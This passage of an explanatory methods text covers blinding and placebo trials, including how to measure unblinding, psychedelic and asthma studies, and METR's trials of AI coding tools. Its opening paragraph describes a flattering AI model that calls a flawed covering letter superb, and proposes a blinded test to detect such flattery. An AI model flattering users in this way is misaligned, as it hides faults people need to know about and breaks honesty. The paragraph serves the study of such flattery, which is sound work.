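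Tact and flattery are harder to tell apart, since both are pleasant to read and a formula that counts friendly words would score them alike. A tactful assistant will still tell a job applicant, kindly, that a covering letter is twice as long as it should be, whereas a flattering one will call the letter superb. To compare two assistants, a team could plant one serious fault in each of 50 letters and have applicants revise them with one assistant or the other. Someone who doesn't know which assistant each applicant used would then count how many faults remain.

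## Checking whether the blinding held, and what to do when it cannot

Even with a convincing sham or carefully hidden names, people may work out which option they have. One patient may get a dry mouth from the drug, another may notice no change after six weeks, and a ChatGPT user may recognise a phrase that ChatGPT often uses. Researchers call this unblinding, and they check for it by asking people which option they think they had and comparing the guesses with the truth.

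### Collecting the guesses

Researchers should ask everyone they describe as blinded, including the people who score the outcomes, to guess which treatment was given, and should plan this question before the trial begins. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* reports a trial of the psychedelic drug psilocybin in which researchers added the question part-way through, so only some participants answered it.

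When participants are asked to guess their treatment affects how often they are right. *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* describes an experiment in which people took a placebo and two small doses of LSD in separate sessions. At the end of each session, they correctly identified which they had taken 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. At the end of the study they were right 64 per cent of the time, probably because they could now compare the sessions. It is therefore worth asking twice, once soon after the first treatment or the first day's use, before any benefit has had time to appear, and again after the last outcome measurement but before anyone reveals the assignments. If the early question might prompt people to look for clues, the team can ask it of only a random half of them.

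Researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* advises against it, because how many people choose it depends heavily on the question's wording. In the ORBITA stent trial, 99 per cent of patients answered "don't know" just after their assignment. In another trial, which the paper considers equally well blinded, 60 per cent gave that answer.

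Asking in two steps avoids the problem. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reanalyses an American trial of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of 277 patients on the drug, 170 said they didn't know what they were taking. When the researchers asked them to guess anyway, 79 said statin and 86 said placebo, which suggests they didn't know.

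As in a pilot, participants should also say how confident they are in their guess and why they made it. "The tablets tasted bitter" points to a flaw in the sham, while "my mood lifted" may only mean that the drug works.

### Bang's index

A blinding index turns the guesses into a number. Bang's index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004, gives each group its own figure:

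(number who guessed correctly − number who guessed wrongly) / everyone in the group who answered.

"Don't know" answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number. Here is an invented trial with 100 patients in each group.

| Group (invented figures) | Guessed real | Guessed sham | Don't know | Bang's index |
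|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real procedure | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20)/100 = +0.40 |
| Sham procedure | 50 | 30 | 20 | (30 − 50)/100 = −0.20 |

The sham patients also lean towards "real", which makes their index negative, so the +0.40 need not mean that blinding failed. People who volunteer for a trial often hope for the real treatment and assume they got it. A difference in belief between the groups could bias the comparison, but here it is small, with 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other believing they had the real procedure.

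The two indices add up to 0.20 for the whole trial. Half of that sum is the difference in average belief between the groups (0.70 against 0.60), counting "real" as 1, "don't know" as a half and "sham" as 0. If believing in the real procedure, instead of the sham, lowers a patient's reported pain by 1 point out of 10, this difference would add roughly 0.1 points to the procedure's apparent benefit. If everyone had guessed correctly, the sum would be 2 and the full point would be added.

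The indices are also imprecise. With 100 patients in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the sum runs from about −0.03 to 0.43. Some researchers call blinding adequate if an index lies within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 on a looser standard. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe these cutoffs as ad hoc and warn against relying on them.

They also describe a Chinese acupuncture trial that shows why both groups matter. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1, the worst possible score. But 19 of the 21 patients who had the sham also guessed that it was real, so the sham was evidently convincing. In the schizophrenia app trial described earlier, the guesses give indices of +0.56 for the app and −0.24 for the timer, assuming everyone had to choose.

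### When recovery is the clue

When a treatment works, patients can guess that they received it because they feel better. Suppose a sham is perfect, so patients can judge only by whether they improve. Sixty of 100 improve after the real procedure and 40 of 100 after the sham. Everyone who improved guesses "real" and everyone else guesses "sham". Both groups then have an index of +0.20, and the sum of 0.40 suggests that the blinding failed, even though the patients' only clue was whether they had improved.

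Some analysts try to correct for failed blinding by looking only at patients who guessed their treatment wrongly, on the grounds that these patients were truly blind. In this example, the wrong guessers are the patients who had the real procedure but did not improve and the sham patients who did improve, so the procedure would look extremely harmful. Among the correct guessers, it would look far more effective than its true benefit of 20 percentage points.

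A trial of spinal manipulation for chronic back pain shows a milder version of this pattern. In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues (2026) analysed 98 patients who had 12 sessions of either real manipulation or a sham, in which the practitioner pushed more slowly on the buttocks. After the first, sixth and last sessions, patients were asked which treatment they thought they were receiving. Both groups tended to guess "real" each time, with final blinding indices of +0.55 for real manipulation and −0.43 for the sham. The sum was only 0.13, so the groups' beliefs were similar.

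| Average pain at four weeks (0–100) | Real manipulation | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Patient believed it was real | 15.5 (38 people) | 22.5 (35 people) |
| Patient believed it was a sham | 19.5 (11 people) | 42.4 (14 people) |

Among patients who guessed correctly, the real group had 26.9 points less pain than the sham group. Among those who guessed wrongly, the difference was 3.0 points, with an interval from 12.7 points less pain to 6.7 more. Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues say that this contrast highlights the importance of blinding. It may, but the 14 sham patients who guessed correctly were in far more pain than anyone else, and they may have guessed correctly because they still hurt. The researchers did find that the blinding indices varied with whether patients had improved. The difference between the whole groups, calculated from weighted averages of the table's figures, is about 12 points.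 This remains the best estimate because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

Asking patients why they guessed a particular treatment can show whether their guess affected their outcome or their outcome affected their guess. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports a trial that asked patients for their reasons at week nine. Of the 26 placebo patients who guessed correctly, 12 cited a lack of improvement, and another eight cited both this and few or no side effects. Only one gave a different reason.

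Researchers in the same trial compared the share of patients who guessed correctly with 50 per cent, but they mistakenly counted "unsure" as a wrong guess. This made the placebo group's result borderline (p = 0.053). In that group, 26 people guessed correctly, 8 guessed wrongly and 5 were unsure, which gives a Bang's index of 0.46, with an interval from about 0.21 to 0.72. Placebo patients were clearly better than chance at identifying their treatment, even if most of them did so by noticing that they had not improved.

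### The dispute over testing at the end of a trial

The CONSORT checklist used to ask how researchers had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) explain in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* that the checklist's editors removed this item because they lacked evidence for the practice and doubted whether any such test is valid. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still omits it. By the end of a trial, patients and doctors usually know how the patient has fared, so a correct guess may mean that the blinding failed or that they inferred the treatment from the result. Marking trials down for correct guesses would therefore most penalize trials of the most effective treatments.

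*TIDieR-Placebo*, a separate checklist for describing shams, does ask researchers to report whether they measured blinding and what they found, though it adds that a failed check doesn't make a trial invalid. Supporters of testing can also point out that readers rarely get this information. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a Danish specialist in trial methods, which found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials (2 per cent) reported testing whether the blinding had worked.

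The case against testing is strong for late guesses about a treatment that may have worked, but much weaker for early guesses. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* itself says that checks before a trial can help prevent unblinding. An early check can't show that the blinding lasted, though, so late guesses are still worth collecting. If both groups hold the same beliefs at the end, belief can't easily explain a difference in outcome. Differing beliefs are less informative, because either a leak or a real benefit may have caused them.

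### The Parkinson's transplant trial

In the 1990s, surgeons tried to treat Parkinson's disease by transplanting dopamine-producing cells from human embryos into patients' brains. They tested the transplant in 40 people with advanced disease, some of whom had a sham operation instead. *Persistent dyskinesias in patients with fetal tissue transplantation for Parkinson disease* reports that the patients and the doctors who examined them stayed blinded for 12 months, after which sham patients could choose to have the transplant.

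Patients scored the change in their disease from −3 (worse) to 3 (better). According to *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, the transplant group averaged 0 after a year and the sham group −0.4, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). If the 40 patients were split evenly between the groups, the margin of error for that difference was about 1.2 points either way, so a moderate benefit remained possible.

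McRae, Cherin and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Perceived Treatment on Quality of Life and Medical Outcomes*, followed 30 of these patients, 12 with transplants and 18 with the sham. The researchers found only two differences or changes over time when they compared patients by the actual operation, but many when they compared them by the operation patients believed they had received. In every case, those who believed they had received the transplant were doing better. Ratings by medical staff who didn't know the assignments followed a similar pattern.

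McRae and colleagues conclude that the placebo effect was very strong. Their study is the most famous evidence that belief can matter more than the operation, but patients were not randomly assigned their beliefs. Parkinson's symptoms vary, and a patient who happened to have a good year had good reason to think she had received the cells. The staff's ratings fit this explanation just as well as a placebo effect, since the staff would also have seen that she was doing better. Asking patients to guess their treatment in the first weeks after surgery, before transplanted cells could plausibly help, would make it easier to distinguish the two explanations. If patients who believed early on that they had received the cells later did better, the case for a placebo effect would be stronger, although more optimistic or healthier patients might also be more inclined to believe this.

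### Drugs that nobody can mistake

Psychedelic drugs are among the hardest treatments to blind. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026) gave 35 Swedish patients a single dose of either psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin meant to make the placebo less obvious. They excluded anyone who had used psychedelics before, since experienced users would recognise the effects.

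Niacin did little to hide which drug patients had taken. A year later, 16 of 17 psilocybin patients and all 16 niacin patients who answered identified their drug correctly, with average confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The blinding indices are 0.88 for psilocybin and 1.00 for niacin, so their sum is close to its maximum of 2. Most patients probably knew within hours. Ninety minutes after the dose, they rated the intensity of the experience at 7.1 out of 10 on psilocybin and 1.2 on niacin. A year of better or worse health may also have given them a clue.

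The raters who scored the patients' depression were also supposed to be blind, and the researchers told patients not to tell them which treatment they suspected they had received. On day 8, the raters still guessed the treatment correctly for 12 of 17 psilocybin patients and 15 of 17 niacin patients. By then, depression scores had fallen by 7.3 points more with psilocybin than with niacin (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 12.9). There is no way to know how much of this difference came from the drug and how much from elation in one group and disappointment in the other.

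Patients who hoped for a breakthrough but spent the day lying in a quiet room on niacin, a vitamin, may well have been disappointed and felt worse than ordinary placebo patients, which would make psilocybin look better. After six weeks only one of the 17 niacin patients was free of depression, whereas Yngwe and colleagues cite about 30 per cent for the comparison groups of ordinary antidepressant trials. Seventeen people are too few to prove anything, and these patients may have been harder to treat.

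Giroday (2026), in *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers*, reports on a review which found that blinding had been checked in only 33 of 112 psychedelic trials. In trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, blinding failed for more than 90 per cent of participants. Concern about unblinding was also one reason the US Food and Drug Administration rejected MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress in 2024.

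One response is to treat these trials as unblinded and compare them with trials of other treatments that patients knew they were taking. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (Williams, Barnett and Szigeti, 2026) compared eight psychedelic trials with 16 trials of openly given antidepressants. Patients improved by about the same amount in both, with a difference of 0.3 points on a standard depression scale (interval −1.4 to 2.0) in favour of the antidepressants. Psychedelics usually beat their placebos by a wide margin, but if patients taking them improve no more than patients openly taking antidepressants, some of that margin may come from control groups that do unusually badly.

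The comparison can't establish that the treatments are equally good because, as *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* points out, the patients, treatment intensity and timing of measurements differed between the two sets of trials. Williams, Barnett and Szigeti also found that antidepressant patients did 1.3 points better in open trials than in blinded ones, while psychedelic patients showed no clear difference. They take this to confirm that psychedelic trials are always open in practice. But the interval for psychedelics includes a difference as large as the one for antidepressants, so the guesses are much better evidence for that conclusion.

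Researchers can sometimes make it harder for participants to guess what they received. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* told participants that they might get a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a stimulant, but gave them only psilocybin or placebo. Somebody who feels slightly odd then has several possible explanations. This suits the small doses in that study, but no list of alternatives will disguise a full dose of psilocybin. It also involves telling people something false, so it needs the same safeguards as any other misdescription.

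### How much damage unblinding does

The evidence conflicts on whether a lack of blinding exaggerates benefits. Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes, and found that the unblinded assessors generally saw larger benefits. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites similar findings and an analysis of 228 meta-analyses that linked a lack of blinding to exaggerated effects. MetaBLIND, a large later study on which Hróbjartsson also worked, compared blinded with unblinded trials within the same meta-analyses and found no difference on average.

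Having two assessors judge the same patients gives the cleaner comparison, because nothing besides blinding can differ between the two sets of results. But researchers who use both kinds of assessor may do so because they expect bias, so their trials may exaggerate the usual problem. MetaBLIND covered a much more ordinary range of trials, but those trials differed in many ways besides blinding. Some of the "blinded" trials had probably become unblinded, as the psilocybin trial did, which would hide a real effect of blinding. For patient-reported outcomes, MetaBLIND's margin of error was also wide enough to allow a substantial bias in either direction.

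A third possibility is that knowing who received which treatment matters less than how good the sham is. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a meta-analysis of physical, psychological and self-help treatments for pain, found that results depended partly on how closely the control resembled the treatment, especially in the setting and the amount of contact with a therapist. In the few trials that reported how well blinding had worked, its success made no clear difference to the results.

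The within-trial evidence seems the more convincing reason to keep using blinded assessors, especially for outcomes that need judgement. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to dismiss a trial just because it was open-label.

### Recognising a model by its style

Blinded tests of AI tools need the same check. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include a good example from an American trial, in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations made by either an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. The cardiologists said they didn't know the source in 43 per cent of cases, and the indices were 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers'. The trial's roughly 3,500 cases are enough to show that the cardiologists guessed better than chance, but the difference in belief is far too small to have much influence.

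A chatbot's answer reveals more about its source than a scan reading does. Regular users know how long an assistant's answers usually are and how they begin, so some may have recognised GPT-4o in the blind tests described earlier.

Asking voters to identify the models is a sensible start, but their guesses can mislead in the same way as a patient's. Suppose a devoted GPT-4o user can't recognise either model and assumes the answer she likes better is GPT-4o's. If she prefers GPT-4o's answers 60 per cent of the time, she will also guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, and her index will be +0.20 even though she can't tell which model is which.

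A separate panel avoids this. The team shows pairs of answers to regular users of both assistants who aren't voting, and asks them which model wrote each answer and how they could tell. If they are right about half the time, voters probably can't identify the models by style. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, the team can remove the giveaways they mention, such as a characteristic greeting. As with the list of five drugs, but without the deception, it can also mix in answers from several other models and tell voters that any pair may include them.

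When the panel still recognises the models, the team should describe the vote as partly unblinded. It can compare voters who use these assistants regularly with people who have never tried them. Newcomers can't recognise a style they haven't seen, so if they show the same preference, loyalty to a name is probably not the cause. If only the regular users prefer GPT-4o, the cause could be loyalty or a taste acquired through use, and only an experiment with false or hidden labels could show which.

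The LSD experiment suggests that people recognise an option more easily once they have tried the others. In a trial lasting weeks, giving each person only one assistant would therefore protect the blinding better, though the trial would need many more people.

### When nobody can hide the AI

Some comparisons can't be blinded. A programmer knows whether she is allowed to use an AI coding tool, and she would recognize a sham version within minutes.

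METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an open trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent). According to METR, the developers overestimated the speedup from AI by about 40 percentage points on average, which means they believed it had made them roughly 20 per cent faster.

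A survey of those 16 people would have shown a solid gain. They expected the tools to help, which would normally bias the result in the tools' favour, so it is hard to attribute the slowdown to the lack of blinding. But the finding applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on code they already knew well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results the following February with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

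| Group | Change in time taken with AI | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Original developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no.

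Random assignment can't fix this, because it only covers the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her 20 per cent of her time. If she holds back two of the four tasks it helps with, the trial will show a saving of only 12.5 per cent.

Other problems appeared after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that its new figures understate the gain, but it regards them as very weak evidence of how large the gain is.

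METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which more people might complete, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also randomly assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more AI enthusiasts and require more participants for the same precision.

### Adjusting for expectations

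If researchers can't hide who gets the treatment, they can at least measure what people expect and try to subtract its influence by including it in the analysis as a covariate. Suppose employees with an AI assistant rate their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and employees without one at 4.5. The first group had expected 6 and the second 4. Within each group, people who expected one point more were 0.3 points more satisfied on average. The two-point difference in expectations therefore corresponds to 0.6 points of satisfaction, which reduces the estimated benefit from 1.0 to 0.4 points.

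Expectation ratings depend on when researchers collect them. In the psilocybin trial, patients rated their expectations before the dose, and the two groups averaged 56.7 and 56.8 out of 100. Adjusting for such similar ratings changes almost nothing, and it can't correct for the bias that arose later, when patients realised what they had taken. The employees should rate their expectations after they learn whether they will get the assistant but before they use it, because later ratings would partly reflect how well it works.

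Even then, the adjustment is rough. People answer questions about expectations inconsistently, which makes the link with satisfaction look weaker than it is. If only 60 per cent of the variation in their answers reflects real differences in expectation, the true figure for that link is 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the adjusted benefit falls from 0.4 to nothing. The adjustment can also subtract too much, because someone may expect more when she knows that her work suits the tool, and some of the real benefit is then removed. An adjusted result can show how fragile the finding is, but it doesn't replace blinding.

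### Assessors who don't know

Blinded assessors could have helped in METR's study, where developers said that the quality of their finished work sometimes differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation they wrote. Reviewers who don't know whether AI was used could score these differences, and the time spent on each task could be taken from software logs instead of memory. Comments in a familiar AI style might still reveal which code was written with AI, so the reviewers should also record their guesses about whether it was used.

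Blinding the assessors removes only the assessors' bias. A developer who resents working by hand may do it carelessly, and a blinded reviewer will correctly rate the code as worse.

### Word games against a companion chatbot

Another substitute for blinding is an active control. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, affects people's social lives. They randomly assigned 183 American online workers to chat with it or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days.

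Like the chatbot, the games involved typing words alone on a device, offered something new each day, gave small rewards and advertised subscriptions. People in both groups sent screenshots to prove they had taken part, had two interviews with a researcher and did their task on 6.6 days a week. These similarities make it unlikely that routine, attention or the interviews explain a difference between the groups.

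Among the 155 people who finished, the Replika and game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. The Replika users did express more need for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), but not at the end. Replika may have made people want company, or the games may have taken their minds off it. A third group with no daily task would have helped to show which.

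Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52). The same link appeared in the control group, who played word games (0.33), so some of it may come from people who give high ratings to everything. For positive effects in particular, the link was much stronger with the chatbot by the last day (0.71 against 0.16), which suggests that a habit of giving high ratings doesn't explain all of it.

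Few people expect word games to make them less lonely, so the control couldn't match the expectations people had of Replika. That difference should have favoured Replika in the self-reports, so unblinding is unlikely to explain the lack of a benefit. The trial's size is a more likely explanation. With about 78 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect on loneliness, good or bad.

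## Deciding whether relief that a sham also gives is a real benefit

When a treatment does no better than its sham, people conclude that the component under test adds nothing, that the patients did not improve, or that the patients only said they improved. A sham comparison directly tests only whether the component adds anything.

| Claim | Does a tie with the sham support it? | Evidence that would support it |
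|---|---|---|
| The component adds nothing | Only if the trial was precise enough to exclude a difference worth having | A large, well-blinded comparison with a sham |
| The patients did not improve | No | Their scores before and after |
| The patients only said they improved | No | A measure that doesn't depend on their word, such as a breathing test |

In FIDELITY, the Finnish trial of worn knee cartilage, the surgery and sham groups both improved by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale, and trimming the cartilage made no clear difference. A doctor would be going well beyond the evidence to tell one of these patients that her recovery was imaginary or that the sham cured her. FIDELITY had no untreated group to show how much patients would have improved anyway, and CSAW's untreated shoulder patients gained nearly 9 points on a 48-point scale.

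### Equivalence margins

An article in The Conversation argues that surgeons should offer patients sham surgery. It cites a review of 53 trials and says the sham was as good as the real operation in over half of them. But many of those trials were too small to show that the two were equally effective.

Researchers who want to claim that two treatments are practically equal should choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are prepared to ignore, before they see the results. The claim holds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the invented trials below, patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, individual results have a standard deviation of 2, and the margin is 1 point either way. Positive numbers mean the real procedure did better.

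| Patients in each group (invented) | Real minus sham | 95 per cent interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.5 | No | Unknown |
| 200 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 20 patients in each group, the real procedure could still be 1.5 points better than the sham, which patients might well notice. With 1,000 in each group, the observed difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

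Even if two treatments are equally effective, a trial needs about 85 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 1 point, and about 340 for a margin of half a point. The margin should reflect what patients would notice. If researchers choose it after seeing the results, they can make it wide enough to show equivalence.

Someone who only wants to know whether an operation is worth having needs just the end of the confidence interval that shows the largest plausible benefit. This is why Moseley's knee trial and CSAW are informative. But equivalence is easier to claim when many patients don't get their assigned treatment, as happened in CSAW.

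### An inhaler that patients could hardly tell from a sham

Asthma is useful for studying felt relief because researchers can measure a patient's breathing as well as ask how she feels. In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011) recruited 46 people whose airways opened in response to albuterol, a common asthma drug. The 39 who finished made 12 visits each, in randomised order: three with an albuterol inhaler, three with a placebo inhaler, three with sham acupuncture and three with no treatment.

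For two hours after each treatment, the researchers repeatedly measured how much air the patient could blow out in one second. They also asked how much her symptoms had improved, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and converted the answer to a percentage.

| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
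| How often lung function rose by at least 12% | 77% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Average improvement patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Patients who believed the treatment was genuine | 73% | 66% | 85% | – |

The shams improved lung function no more than no treatment did, while albuterol improved it nearly three times as much. Yet patients reported almost as much relief from the shams as from the drug. If the researchers had relied on self-reports alone, they might have concluded that albuterol does nothing. Similar reported relief therefore doesn't show that a treatment is inert.

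Wechsler and colleagues call the reported improvements "equivalent" without having set an equivalence margin. Patients reported 5 points more improvement with albuterol than with the placebo inhaler. The p-value was 0.12, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 11, and some patients would care about an extra 11 points of relief. Because the researchers made several comparisons, they set the threshold for significance at a p-value of 0.008, which would have required a difference of about 9 points. Even an 11-point benefit from the drug would be less than half the 24-point difference between the placebo inhaler and no treatment.

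Response bias could explain some of those 24 points. Wechsler and colleagues think this unlikely because patients reported some improvement even without treatment, when they had no reason to expect any. But the researchers also say that untreated patients overwhelmingly reported no improvement. A patient who wanted to be agreeable would answer in much the same way, reporting improvement after an inhaler and none without treatment.

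The researchers also didn't ask about symptoms before each treatment, and some patients may have had none while resting. Any patients without symptoms might have based their answers on what they thought they had just inhaled.

Even if the relief was real, it could be dangerous. Science-Based Medicine's *asthma placebo and how not to kill your patients* points out that inflammation in asthma can do lasting damage, and that doctors can measure blocked airways easily and cheaply. If a sham makes a patient feel better without opening her airways, she may put off using the inhaler she needs. The trial's US government funder says in *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma* that treatment should improve lung function as well as relieve distress.

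With chronic pain, though, the pain itself is often the main thing the patient wants treated, so relief from a sham would be valuable to her if it were real and didn't hide a disease that needs treatment.

### How much a placebo relieves pain

Henry Beecher's 1955 review, *The powerful placebo*, did much to build the placebo's reputation. Maher, Traeger and colleagues (2021), in *Placebos in clinical care*, note that Beecher counted all the improvement in placebo groups as a placebo effect, including what would have happened anyway. Even so, in one of his trials only two of nine soldiers got satisfactory relief from a placebo, compared with all nine who took methadone.

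Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche instead measured the difference between placebo and no treatment. Their Cochrane review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, reports results from 202 trials, including the average effect on pain mentioned earlier, about 5 points out of 100. They conclude that placebos generally have no important clinical effects, and that an effect on patients' reports is difficult to distinguish from biased reporting.

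Only 16 of the 202 trials had a low risk of bias, and the results for pain varied widely. The average effect was 0.68 in four acupuncture trials by an overlapping group of researchers and 0.13 in three other pain trials.

Maher and colleagues argue that placebos have little to offer in ordinary care because a typical patient wouldn't notice the average improvement of 5 points. But the average would also be 5 if one patient in five improved by 25 points and the others not at all.

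Other critics say that Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche pooled outcomes that placebos affect with outcomes they don't. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* separates objective measures into physical and biochemical ones, and reports evidence of placebo effects only on the physical ones. The asthma trial doesn't fit that pattern, since lung function is a physical measure and neither sham improved it.

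Howick and colleagues asked instead whether treatments add any more than placebos do. In trials with an untreated group, they compared what the placebo added to no treatment with what the treatment added to the placebo. The two amounts rarely differed significantly, and Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2016) report in *Correction* that fixing a statistical error strengthened this conclusion. The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that placebos and treatments contribute equally, however. In the trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled, the active treatment added nearly three times as much as the sham did.

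Ted Kaptchuk, a placebo researcher at Harvard who also worked on the asthma trial, is a leading defender of context effects. Kaptchuk, Hemond and Miller (2020), in *Placebos in chronic pain*, argue that the brain constructs pain partly from its own predictions, which it learns from experience. In many people with chronic pain, the nervous system has come to amplify ordinary signals. A treatment ritual might change the brain's predictions, mostly without the patient's awareness, and so reduce the pain itself as well as what she says about it.

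Biological evidence shows that placebos can relieve pain. Researchers have traced part of this relief to opioids that the body makes itself, which patients' politeness alone wouldn't explain. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement in a given trial is such relief.

### Placebos that patients know are placebos

If the context of a treatment can relieve pain, doctors might be able to use it without deceiving patients. In an open-label placebo trial, researchers tell patients that the pill contains no active ingredient and usually add that placebos can help.

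*Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) tested for three weeks whether placebo pills help people with irritable bowel syndrome who know the pills are placebos. The untreated group had matching contact with staff, so attention alone shouldn't explain a difference. According to *Placebos as a Source of Agency*, patients who knowingly took two placebo pills a day reported better quality of life and a greater reduction in symptoms than untreated patients.

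Ashar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, studied 101 adults with chronic back pain. A month after an injection they were told was salt water, patients reported less pain, better mood and better sleep than people who received only their usual care. Brain scans also showed changes in activity during back pain. The scans make it less likely that patients reported improvement only to be polite, but they can't show how much their pain decreased.

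*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 open-label placebo trials with 4,648 participants. This section compares its figures with Cochrane's, although the two reviews covered different conditions and used somewhat different control groups.

| Average effect, in standard deviations (95 per cent interval) | What patients reported | Other outcomes |
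|---|---|---|
| Ordinary placebos, Cochrane | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24), reported by observers |
| Open-label placebos, Fendel and colleagues | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29), measured objectively |

In both reviews, placebos had a larger effect on what patients reported than on objective measures. This could reflect response bias, as sceptics argue, or a real effect on pain, which would also appear mainly in patients' reports. The results also don't exclude an effect of open-label placebos on objective measures, because the interval for that effect extends to 0.29.

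Maher and colleagues criticise how researchers run trials in which people know they are getting a placebo. Researchers explain at length to all participants why placebos work, then tell the control group that it won't get one. In one trial the explanation lasted 15 minutes and was repeated on day 11. The control group's disappointment may make the placebo look more effective than it is.

One trial reported benefits lasting five years, but it followed up only the people who took the placebo. Maher and colleagues also find it odd that open-label placebos seem to work better than ordinary ones, since patients who know they are taking a placebo should expect less from it.

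Fendel and colleagues partly resolve this puzzle. An earlier review, cited by Maher and colleagues, estimated the benefit for patients at 0.72 standard deviations. Fendel and colleagues included more trials and estimated it at 0.47. The earlier estimate may have been higher because positive results were published sooner than negative ones.

Fendel and colleagues also treated response bias leniently in their review. A standard checklist would have rated the trials at high risk of bias because participants who knew their group reported their own outcomes. The reviewers lowered that rating to "some concerns" because knowing about the placebo is part of how the treatment is supposed to work, and every trial would otherwise have received the worst rating. Their choice is understandable, but it means the better ratings are not evidence that the trials avoided response bias.

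A better test would use behaviour that requires some sacrifice from the patient. Someone who wants to please a researcher may take two points off her pain score, but she is less likely to go without painkillers she needs. Two of the trials that Fendel and colleagues included used open-label placebos to try to reduce opioid use after surgery. More trials of this kind, with larger groups, could be more informative than another set of questionnaires.

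It seems likely that context gives some people real pain relief, that the average benefit is small, and that politeness accounts for an unknown part of it. This is too little to justify The Conversation's proposal to offer sham surgery honestly, under the name "minimally invasive surgery". The trials that Fendel and colleagues pooled mostly used pills and sprays, and none used a sham knee operation. The proposed name could also mislead, because surgeons already use it for keyhole operations that repair something.

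### When the parts don't add

Subtracting the sham group's result assumes that the context effect is the same with a working treatment as with a sham. The psychologist Irving Kirsch questioned this assumption in 2000. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* illustrates that the context effect may be smaller or larger when a drug is present.

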